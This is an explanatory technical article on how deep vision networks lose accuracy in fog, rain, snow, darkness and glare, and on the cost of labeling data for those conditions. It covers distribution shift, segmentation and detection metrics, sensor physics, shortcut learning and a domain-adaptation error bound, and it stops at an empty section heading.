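# Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Computer Vision Under Adverse Conditions and Limited Training Data

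## Image and 3D scene understanding, distribution shift, and the cost of labels

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with extracting information from images and other sensor recordings, such as which objects a photograph contains, where the road ends, or how far away the next car is. Most current systems are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple computations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set by training on examples. These networks work well when their inputs resemble the training examples. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and failing sensors produce inputs that don't, and examples from those conditions are scarce because people must record them and label them by hand. Research on robustness, which draws most of its evidence from driving, looks for ways to keep a network accurate in such conditions without thousands of hours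 of new labeling.

Robustness here concerns natural degradation, not adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the network err. However, *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found losses of similar size from both.

### How a network learns, and what it puts out

A labeled example is a pair: an input $x$, such as a photograph, and the correct answer $y$. A network with parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong the prediction is. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

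$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice, a program takes a small batch of examples, computes whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

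The average in that formula causes much of the trouble in bad weather. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the average loss over the training set approximates the expected loss over all the data the network will encounter, and that this approximation is sound when both sets of data come from the same distribution. An average can also hide rare failures. If one training image in a thousand shows fog, a network can fail on all the foggy images and still have a low average loss.

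The meaning of $x$ and $y$ depends on the task. A classifier takes an image and outputs one probability per class for the whole image. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a two-megapixel image needs two million predictions. These predictions are not independent, because neighboring pixels mostly belong to the same thing. Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii (2023) note in *Semantic Image Segmentation* that methods therefore often add terms to the per-pixel loss that favor consistent regions and smooth boundaries. Semantic segmentation does not distinguish between two adjacent cars, whereas object detection returns a separate box for each object, with a class and a confidence. In 3D, each box also has a position, a size and a heading.

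Depth estimation returns a distance for every pixel. Its training signal rarely comes from human annotators; a lidar, a second camera or the motion of a single camera can provide it. Point-cloud labeling takes a list of 3D coordinates from a lidar, usually with the strength of each returning laser pulse, and assigns a class to every point. Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) built the lidar dataset *SemanticKITTI* from drives around Karlsruhe, and each input is one full turn of the rotating sensor.

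### Scoring the output

The standard score for segmentation, in images and point clouds alike, is intersection over union (IoU). For one class it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ the pixels wrongly given it, and $FN$ the pixels of that class that the network missed. The mean over all classes is mIoU.

Suppose a test image consists of 25,000 road pixels and 1,700 rider pixels. The network labels 24,700 of the road pixels correctly and the other 300 as rider. It labels 700 of the rider pixels correctly and the other 1,000 as road, so 95.1% of all pixels are correct. The IoU is 24,700 / (24,700 + 1,000 + 300) = 0.95 for road and 700 / (700 + 300 + 1,000) = 0.35 for rider, which gives a mean IoU (mIoU) of 0.65. A network that labeled the whole image road would still get 93.6% of the pixels right, but its mIoU would be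 0.47.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) presents a dataset of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The segmentation network DeepLabv3+, trained on these conditions, reached an IoU of 93.4% for road but only 36.0% for rider, with a mean of 70.0% over the 19 classes. A mean over that many classes can hide poor performance on one of them. If the rider score fell to zero, mIoU would drop by only 1.9 points. Per-class figures are therefore worth checking when a paper reports them.

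Within a class, IoU also gives more weight to objects that cover more pixels, so one nearby pedestrian can outweigh several distant ones. To correct for this, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a second score that adjusts for each object's size. Much of this research uses the paper's clear-weather street dataset, but most later work reports only plain mIoU.

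Detection needs a different score because its output is a list of any length. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5, though some 3D benchmarks use the distance between the two centers instead. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the network found. To combine the two, predictions are ranked by confidence and accepted one at a time from the top. Recall rises as more correct boxes are accepted, while precision tends to fall, and the area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class. For example, if there are two real cars and the three ranked predictions are correct, wrong and correct, precision is 1 when the first car is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so average precision is the mean of these, 0.83. A detector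 that misses half the objects in a class cannot score above 0.5 for that class, even if all its predicted boxes are correct. The mean of average precision over all classes is mAP.

### Three ways the data can shift

The source domain is the set of conditions for which labeled training data exist, and the target domain is the set of conditions in which the network must work. Under distribution shift, inputs and labels follow different joint distributions in the two domains: $p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$. This problem cannot be solved without assuming that something stays the same across the domains. In an extreme example from Dive into Deep Learning, the correct label for every cat picture changes to "dog" while the pictures stay the same, and no method could detect the change from the pictures.

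The natural assumption about bad weather is that it changes a scene's appearance but not its meaning. This is covariate shift, in which $p(x)$ changes and $p(y|x)$ does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the examples of a network trained by day and used at night, a camera that starts to produce blurred images, and more fog than the designers planned for. Milder shifts occur even in good weather. When Cordts and colleagues tested one network on different parts of Cityscapes, it scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light under clouds.

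Such changes hurt performance because a network can rely on any regularity in its training data, including accidental ones. The same textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on new images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

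Covariate shift describes fog only loosely, because fog can change the correct label for identical pixels. A flat grey patch is nearly always sky or asphalt in clear weather, but in fog it may have a truck behind it. Strictly, fog changes how a given class looks, $p(x|y)$, which *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) lists separately as conditional shift. Most papers still call fog covariate shift.

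A classical statistical correction for covariate shift weights each training example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that examples typical of the target count for more. It requires that every target input could have appeared in the training data. A night image has almost no chance of appearing in a daytime dataset, so its weight grows without bound. Reweighting sunny photographs cannot produce dark ones, so remedies for bad weather have to get their information about the target from another source.

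In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while each class looks the same. Cityscapes, recorded in busy city centers, averages 7.0 people per image, while the older and more suburban KITTI dataset averages 0.8. A network trained on one can predict far too many or too few pedestrians on the other. Weather often changes both the appearance of classes and their frequencies. In *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann et al., 2024), a multi-sensor dataset recorded in Switzerland, clear images contain an average of 9.6 labeled objects such as cars and people, and foggy images contain 2.1. The gap arises partly because some objects are too faint to label and partly because heavy fog tends to lie over the countryside, where there is less traffic.

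Finally, the target may contain objects that belong to none of the network's classes. A segmentation network with 19 classes must assign one of them to every pixel, so it labels a wheelchair as a bicycle, a person or a piece of fence. Hodge and colleagues treat the arrival of a new class as a form of label shift, while *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls it semantic shift and treats it as independent of changes in appearance. The second classification is more useful, because the standard correction for label shift re-estimates how common the known classes are and fails if there are unknown ones, and because making a network robust to snow does not help it handle a wheelchair. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar objects, so it helps to check which of them a paper tested.

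In concept shift, the definition of a label changes. This mostly matters when researchers combine datasets. For example, Cityscapes has separate classes for a rider and the bicycle, while SemanticKITTI labels the two together as a bicyclist.

### What a label costs

Labeling images from the target domain and training on them works against distribution shift, but the labeling is slow. Cordts and colleagues report that drawing and checking the outlines in one Cityscapes image took more than 1.5 hours on average. Coarse polygons took under 7 minutes per image, but they leave out the object boundaries and about a third of the pixels.

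Labeling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average. Annotators first labeled what they could make out in the bad-weather image alone and left the rest blank. They then used the surrounding video and a photograph of the same place on a clear day to fill in what had been invisible, such as the edge of a snow-covered road. At that rate, labeling all 4,006 images would take one person about 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. *MUSES* used a similar two-pass procedure, with lidar and other sensors as further evidence, and needed more than 4.5 hours per image, ranging from 3 hours for easy scenes to 8 hours 40 minutes for the hardest. Its annotators also separated individual objects, so the figure is not strictly comparable with ACDC's.

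The second pass is worthwhile. Brödermann and colleagues trained the same network on first-pass labels and on final ones, and the final labels raised mIoU on their own test set from 73.8 to 77.1 but made no real difference on clear-weather Cityscapes. Software that proposes outlines for a person to correct can reduce drawing time, but checking took nearly half the total time for medium-difficulty *MUSES* scenes, the largest group.

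Scenes with adverse conditions are also hard to find. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Sakaridis and colleagues manually searched the 10,000 segmentation images of BDD100K, a large and varied American driving dataset, and found 1,346 with fog, night, rain or snow, of which 23 had fog. At that rate, collecting 1,000 foggy images would require searching more than 400,000. Rare classes pose a similar problem within each image. Cityscapes defined 30 classes but dropped the rarest from its benchmark, which left 19, and in *SemanticKITTI* motorcyclists make up a few thousandths of a percent of the points.

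Point clouds are harder to label than photographs because the annotator has to keep turning the scene to see what a cluster of points is. A single scan can take an experienced annotator several hours, according to *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation of LiDAR Point Clouds in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2024). Large datasets reduce this time by overlaying many scans of the same place and labeling them together. Behley and colleagues labeled tiles of 100 by 100 meters, spending 4.5 hours on a residential tile and 1.5 hours on a highway tile. The work took over 1,700 hours in total, or little more than two minutes for each of the 43,000 scans. *KITTI-360* (2021) reports 0.75 minutes per frame with the same approach, far less than the time needed for a Cityscapes image. *Scribble-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022) cut the time per tile to between 10 and 25 minutes by having annotators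 draw a few lines through each object and leave the other points unlabeled.

3D labels are not always more expensive than image labels, but they become so in bad weather, where the shortcut of stacking lidar scans fails. A snowflake moves between scans, so stacking them doesn't help label it. Brödermann and colleagues found their bad-weather lidar data too sparse to label objects in 3D, so they labeled the camera images instead.

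### Remedies, sorted by the data they need

Sakaridis and colleagues' results on ACDC give a rough idea of how much target labels help. A network trained only on Cityscapes scored 38.0 mIoU, and the best of eight methods that also used unlabeled ACDC images reached 45.7. Training on 100 labeled ACDC images, about 330 hours of annotation, gave 47.1, and using all 1,600 labeled training images gave 55.3. These results are from 2021 and used an architecture that was already old. Adaptation without labels has improved greatly since then, but the trade-off between labels and method remains.

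Domain generalization trains on labeled source data, with no data from the target, and aims to work across many unseen target domains. In practice, this separation is not strict. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, complain that many methods said to learn only from computer-generated images also use real photographs. The field has also moved toward backbones pretrained on very large web collections, which probably include many images of fog and snow.

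Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) adds unlabeled target images to the training data, such as images from a drive in the rain, which must be collected but not annotated. Its source-free variant starts from a trained network and does not need the source data. Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates the network on the inputs that arrive during use, so no target images have to be collected in advance. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defined a strict form of TTA that uses only the trained network and those inputs, which suits a company that cannot ship its training data with the product.

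The remaining methods require a small amount of annotation. Fine-tuning continues training on a few labeled target examples, and semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, usually from the same domain. The 2024 lidar method mentioned above uses only 1, 5 or 10 labeled bad-weather scans.

| Family | Labeled source data | Data from the target domain | When the network learns from the target |
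|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Required | None | Never |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Required | Unlabeled images, collected in advance | Before deployment |
| Source-free adaptation | Only to train the starting network | Unlabeled images, collected in advance | Before deployment |
| Test-time adaptation | Only to train the starting network | The unlabeled test stream | During use |
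| Fine-tuning on few labels | Optional | A few labeled examples | Before deployment |
| Semi-supervised learning | Optional | A few labeled and many unlabeled examples | Before deployment |

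## How bad weather and darkness corrupt sensor data and mislead networks

Light from a scene passes through the air, often a windshield, and then a lens before a camera turns it into numbers, and bad conditions can degrade the signal at every stage. Drenkow and colleagues divide the causes into the environment, such as fog, the sensor, such as noise, and later processing, such as image compression. The choice of remedy depends more on whether the damage destroys information that the task needs or only changes how that information appears in the recording. No network can recover destroyed information, but a better network could handle the change in appearance.

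### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets deflect part of the light traveling from an object to the camera, and they also redirect daylight from elsewhere into the camera's view. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, combines both effects. As Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, write it, the recorded brightness at pixel $x$ is

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = \exp(-\beta\, d(x))$$

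Here $J$ is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, and $A$, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance $d$ to the object and on the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which is larger in thicker fog. The observed brightness is a weighted average of $J$ and $A$, and the weight on $A$ grows with distance.

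Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, which makes it about $3/\beta$. A visibility of 100 m therefore means a $\beta$ of about 0.03 per meter, and an object at 50 m keeps $\exp(-1.5)$, or 22%, of its contrast. Suppose a tire has a brightness of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the road behind it 0.40, and the fog 0.85. In clear air the tire and the road differ by 0.30. At 50 m in this fog their values are 0.68 and 0.75, so both are much paler and the difference is only 0.07. At 200 m the difference is below 0.001, less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

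Fog also removes color. Its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter all colors about equally. Mohamed and Huang found nearly equal red, green and blue values for the atmospheric light in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images from two datasets, although the light's average brightness was 0.64 in one dataset and about 0.85 in the other.

The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used the formula to turn clear driving photographs into foggy training images, and describes this assumption as strong but good enough to produce useful images. The model fits less well at night, when streetlights and headlights supply the scattered light and $A$ varies across the image.

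### Fog, rain and snow in a lidar scan

A lidar sends out a short pulse of near-infrared light and times its echo, so the light has to cross the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model the whole returning signal. For a solid object at range $R$, the peak of the received power is

$$P(R) = \frac{C\,P_0\,\rho}{R^2}\,\exp(-2\alpha R)$$

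where $P_0$ is the peak power of the pulse, $C$ is a constant of the sensor and $\rho$ describes how well the object reflects. The division by $R^2$ accounts for the spreading of the reflected light. The attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ is close to zero in clear air, and at 100 m visibility it is about 0.03 per meter, like $\beta$ in the camera model. An echo from 50 m then has $\exp(-3)$, or 5%, of its clear-air power, which makes it as faint as an echo from the same surface at about 220 m on a clear day. If it falls below the sensor's detection threshold, the point is missing from the scan. More laser power is not an easy way out. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four sensors in a fog chamber and noted that lidars usually operate at the limit of eye-safety rules already.

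Fog also produces an echo. Each droplet along the beam reflects a little light, and together these reflections form a broad peak close to the sensor. A lidar that reports only the strongest peak will report the fog whenever its peak exceeds the object's, so the point appears in empty air near the sensor instead of on the object. Hahner and colleagues calculate an example in which thick fog returns a stronger peak than a solid object only 30 m away. This explains why, in their real scans, false points appeared on the open side of a road but hardly at all on the side with a hill, where the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's. Some lidars also report the last echo of each pulse, which reduces the number of false points but leaves many.

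Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and farther apart than fog droplets. A lidar's laser beam widens into a narrow cone as it travels, so one raindrop can block part of the beam while the rest continues. The rain simulation in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) therefore traces many rays within each beam and creates a false measurement if a drop reflects enough light back. Falling snow adds false points, hides objects and weakens the signals they reflect. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) points out that most simulations omit the snow that settles on cars and roads and changes their shape. The paper also questions a widely reported decline of up to 50% in vehicle detection under heavy snow. That figure came from merging datasets recorded with different lidars, so some of the decline may be due to the sensors.

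Fog affects automotive radar much less. The radar's wavelength is about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimeter, so they barely disturb the wave. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with graded fog, leaves its radar data unaltered for this reason.

Missing points and false points lead to different mistakes. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) ran the 3D detector PV-RCNN in simulated fog. As the fog thickened, the detector's range shrank, and in the thickest fog it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car. Hahner and colleagues tested the same detector on real scans after training it only on clear ones. Its average precision for cars was 77.1 in clear weather, 70.2 in light fog and 46.0 in dense fog.

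### Darkness, water and glare

A camera sensor counts photons, and photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average during an exposure, the count fluctuates with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

With shot noise alone, a pixel that collects $N$ photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{N}$, so the ratio falls from 100 for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day to 10 for one that collects 100 at night. The sensor's electronics add read noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which lowers the ratio to $N/\sqrt{N+\sigma^2}$ and matters most in the darkest areas.

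Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% more light than the road behind it. By day the two surfaces give 11,000 and 10,000 photons per pixel, and the difference of 1,000 is about seven times the noise in that difference. At night they give 110 and 100, and the difference of 10 is smaller than the noise, which is about 14. Averaging over 100 neighboring pixels restores the daytime ratio of difference to noise, so a nearby pedestrian is still detectable, but a distant one who covers only a few pixels may not be. Amplifying the signal brightens the image without removing photon noise. A longer exposure collects more photons, but a car at 50 km/h moves almost half a meter in a thirtieth of a second and leaves a blur. Lidar works well in the dark because it supplies its own light.

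Water on the lens or the road can corrupt sensor data. A drop on the lens or windshield is too close to be in focus, so it blurs part of the image, and it also bends light from elsewhere in the scene into the blurred patch. A dry road scatters light in all directions, whereas a wet road acts partly as a mirror. Headlight beams then bounce forward, away from the car, so the asphalt and lane markings look darker, and reflections of taillights and traffic signals appear on the surface. A lidar pulse can also bounce away, leaving a gap in the recorded ground. If the pulse bounces off the road to another car and back, the sensor records a point below the road surface.

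Glare can saturate a camera's sensor. Each pixel can hold only a certain amount of charge, and once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading. A white truck and the low sun behind it can both be recorded at the maximum value, with no edge between them. Bright light also scatters inside the lens and lowers contrast across the rest of the image, much as fog does. Cameras that combine a short and a long exposure avoid some of the saturation.

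### Lost information and changed appearance

Information is lost when two scenes that need different labels give the same recording, or recordings that differ by less than the noise. No processing of that recording can then tell them apart. In fog the loss is gradual, as the camera model makes clear when one solves it for the clear image:

$$J(x) = \frac{I(x) - A\,(1 - t(x))}{t(x)}$$

If the distance and fog density are known, this calculation restores the original contrast, but dividing by $t$ also multiplies the noise. At a visibility of 100 m, the noise is multiplied by 4.5 for an object at 50 m, by 20 at 100 m and by about 400 at 200 m. Fog therefore mostly changes the appearance of the object at 50 m, while the object at 200 m cannot be recovered from the noise.

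Information missing from one recording may exist in another, such as the video and clear-day photographs that ACDC's annotators used. A network can guess that a road continues into the fog, because roads usually do, but that guess would miss a truck stopped there. Sometimes the sensor itself discards information. *Fog-FWL* (2026) recorded the full returning lidar waveform in artificial fog and found that ordinary peak detection discards most of the object returns in dense fog. Better processing of the waveform might recover some of them, but a network that receives only the finished point cloud cannot.

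Retraining experiments give a rough idea of how much of a loss in accuracy is due to unfamiliar appearance. On ACDC, training on labeled bad-weather images recovered more than 17 points of mIoU, so at least that much of the loss cannot have come from missing information. Retraining helped lidar detectors much less. Hahner and colleagues tested five 3D detectors, which scored 31 to 39 points lower for cars in dense fog than in clear weather. Adding simulated fog to the training data recovered only 1.0 to 4.6 points. Keeping only the lidar points that appeared in both the strongest and the last echo, which removes many false ones, raised scores by less than one point. Missing echoes are probably the main cause of the drop, although the simulation is imperfect and the clear and foggy test sets contain different scenes.

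### Texture and other shortcuts

A change in appearance alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Drenkow and colleagues report that accuracy on naturally degraded images is often as much as 30 to 40% lower than on clean ones, including images that people still recognize. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers the simplest explanation, which is that nothing in ordinary training makes a network robust. A network comes to depend on whatever cues work on its training data, as the roadside detector did when it learned a game engine's texture. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

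The best-known candidate for a shortcut in natural photographs is texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image, after training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. With style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, they made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The usual score, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

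$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that matched the shape and the texture. Answers that matched neither do not count. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, scored 22.1%, so it chose the elephant far more often than the cat.

Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. In the same study, a network that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches, and not how they were arranged, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. The group then replaced the textures in the training images with the styles of random paintings. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%, and it became more accurate under almost every distortion they tried, including noise and altered contrast, but not under blur. This fits outdoor conditions, where snow covers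 surface patterns and noise hides them in the dark, while large outlines often remain visible.

Later work has found serious problems with the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object and often contained recognizable pieces of shape, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, shape bias rose as much as it had after training on stylized images.

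Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed color, or destroyed shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. They then compared 20 people with a range of networks on 800 images. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each retained.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Color removed |
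|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

They conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape (small parts and contours) and that better training reduces this dependence. But by their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle destroyed more than 80% of the shape. The larger drop for shape is therefore partly a result of the stronger intervention.

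Another kind of test suggests that networks rely to some extent on surface appearance. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) covered realistic 3D models of objects such as mugs and hammers with the skins of zebras, crocodiles and other animals. Among images that an 18-layer ResNet had classified correctly, the new surfaces reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%. The skins changed color as well as texture, so even this result does not isolate one cue. It seems safe to say that older networks relied too much on small-scale detail, whether that is called texture or local shape, and that newer ones do so much less. However, making a network prefer shape is not a reliable remedy. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on stylized images can improve robustness without changing shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias predicts well how a network will do on new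 data.

### Sensitivity to spatial frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths. Low spatial frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies carry sharp edges, fine detail and most of what people see as grain. Yin and colleagues found that networks can use either. A network trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with only the low frequencies, which looked like blobs of color, classified more than 30% correctly. Another reached 50% using only high frequencies, though the images looked almost blank to people.

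To find a network's weak points, researchers added a single wave pattern of fixed strength to every test image, measured the error, and repeated this for each frequency. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added random noise made it much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a set of tiny photographs with artificial corruptions. Noise training raised accuracy on one type of noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on reduced contrast from 82% to 57%. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter low frequencies, and noise training had made the network depend on those. Training a network to handle grainy night images can therefore make it less accurate in fog.

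Frequency is only part of the explanation. In the same study, training a network with noise that had the same mix of frequencies as the fog lowered its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. Unlike random noise, fog has a structure, and it leaves the scene's pattern in place at lower contrast. Training with a varied mixture of image changes worked better, raising average accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 86%.

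These networks are old, but newer ones are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise in narrow frequency bands and compared 14 people with 76 networks. Noise disrupted people's recognition only within a band one octave wide (from one frequency to its double), while the band that disrupted networks was two to four times wider. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. Vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, tend to weaken high frequencies from layer to layer, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Compression* (2026).

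Large-scale pretraining has not removed the trade-off either. *FastDINOv2* (2025) modified the training of DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabeled photographs, by starting with coarse image content. The modified network made fewer errors under low-frequency disturbances but more under some high-frequency ones. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about images and found that equally strong noise did the most damage at the frequencies to which the models were most sensitive. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), removing high or low frequencies changed models' answers, and their preference for the original answer shrank steadily well before the answer changed. A model that gives the same answer in light fog may therefore already be close to changing it.

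Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data, and those averages no longer fit those signals when every image is dark or pale.

### Unusual poses and backgrounds

Bad weather degrades images and also leads to unusual scenes, such as a truck on its side or a car across the lane. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, handles familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. They used 30 detailed 3D models, mostly vehicles and street objects, which the network classified correctly in 83% of ordinary views. In random positions and rotations, the median accuracy per object was 3.09%, with similar results under bright and dark lighting. Rotations of only 8 to 10 degrees could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

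The 3% figure does not estimate failures on the road, because random poses include upside-down buses and objects too far away to cover many pixels. The sensitivity to small rotations is more worrying. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) shows a slight change in viewing angle reducing the same network's confidence in a teapot from 100% to almost zero. Alcorn and colleagues also added failed poses to the training data, but this did not help much with new objects of the same classes, so the network had apparently not learned how rotation changes the appearance of buses in general.

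By 2024 at least one model had almost matched people at recognizing objects in unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 51 objects upright and rotated and offered two possible names for each image, so guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, and the best of five vision-only networks got 70.1%. Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network had already misclassified, which biased the comparison against networks, but the best vision-only network still reached only 82% on the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model from Google that handles both images and text, scored 97.7%. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time dropped much as the vision-only networks did, so combining images and language was not enough by itself. People's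 accuracy also fell toward the networks' level when they saw an image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, perhaps because recognizing a rotated object takes additional steps. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, gave the most stable features across viewpoints among the vision backbones it compared.

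Backgrounds also affect accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues placed a 3D coffee mug in 408 surroundings. Their network did best against skies and fields and worst in rooms and cities, even though mugs are usually found indoors. Accuracy was lower when the background had more edges, so clutter seems to have mattered more than an implausible setting. In some scenes the network named an object that was not there, such as a birdhouse beside a pond. Fog may even help by hiding distant clutter, whereas reflections on a wet road add to it.

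### A bound on error in new conditions

Learning theory offers a general account of when a network trained in one set of conditions will work in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound for problems with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that a given design could produce, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of one of them, $h$, in the source and target domains. Then

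$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error in familiar conditions, such as clear daylight. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers of this design. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $\epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$ that any single classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve, so it is small only if one classifier can do well in both domains.

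The proof compares $h$ with this best classifier $h^*$. In the source domain, the two disagree on at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the inputs, because at least one is wrong whenever they differ. Moving to the target domain raises their disagreement by at most half the divergence. Adding the target error of $h^*$ gives the bound.

For example, let $h$ make 5% errors in clear weather. Suppose the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 30 percentage points between clear and foggy images, and the best joint classifier makes 3% errors in clear weather and 7% in fog. The error of $h$ in fog is then at most 5 + 30 + 10 = 45%, and may be far lower. This ceiling is often useless for large networks. A flexible enough design includes two classifiers that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image, which makes half the divergence equal to 1 and the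 ceiling higher than 100%.

The bound is more useful for showing the limits of unlabeled data. Labeled source images are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabeled images from both domains can, at least in principle, be used to estimate the divergence, but estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels. A method without target labels can train for low source error and for features that look alike in both domains, but it relies on $\lambda$ being small. This is plausible in light fog, because people can label images from both domains by the same rules, but not in dense fog, because even the best classifier will miss a truck that left no trace in the sensor data.

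Trying to reduce the divergence can also increase $\lambda$. Foggy images tend to contain fewer labeled objects than clear ones, so a method that forces the two sets of features to match overall may map empty foggy road onto the features of cars and pedestrians. The measured divergence would then fall while the error in fog rose, and nobody would notice without labeled foggy images.

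## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

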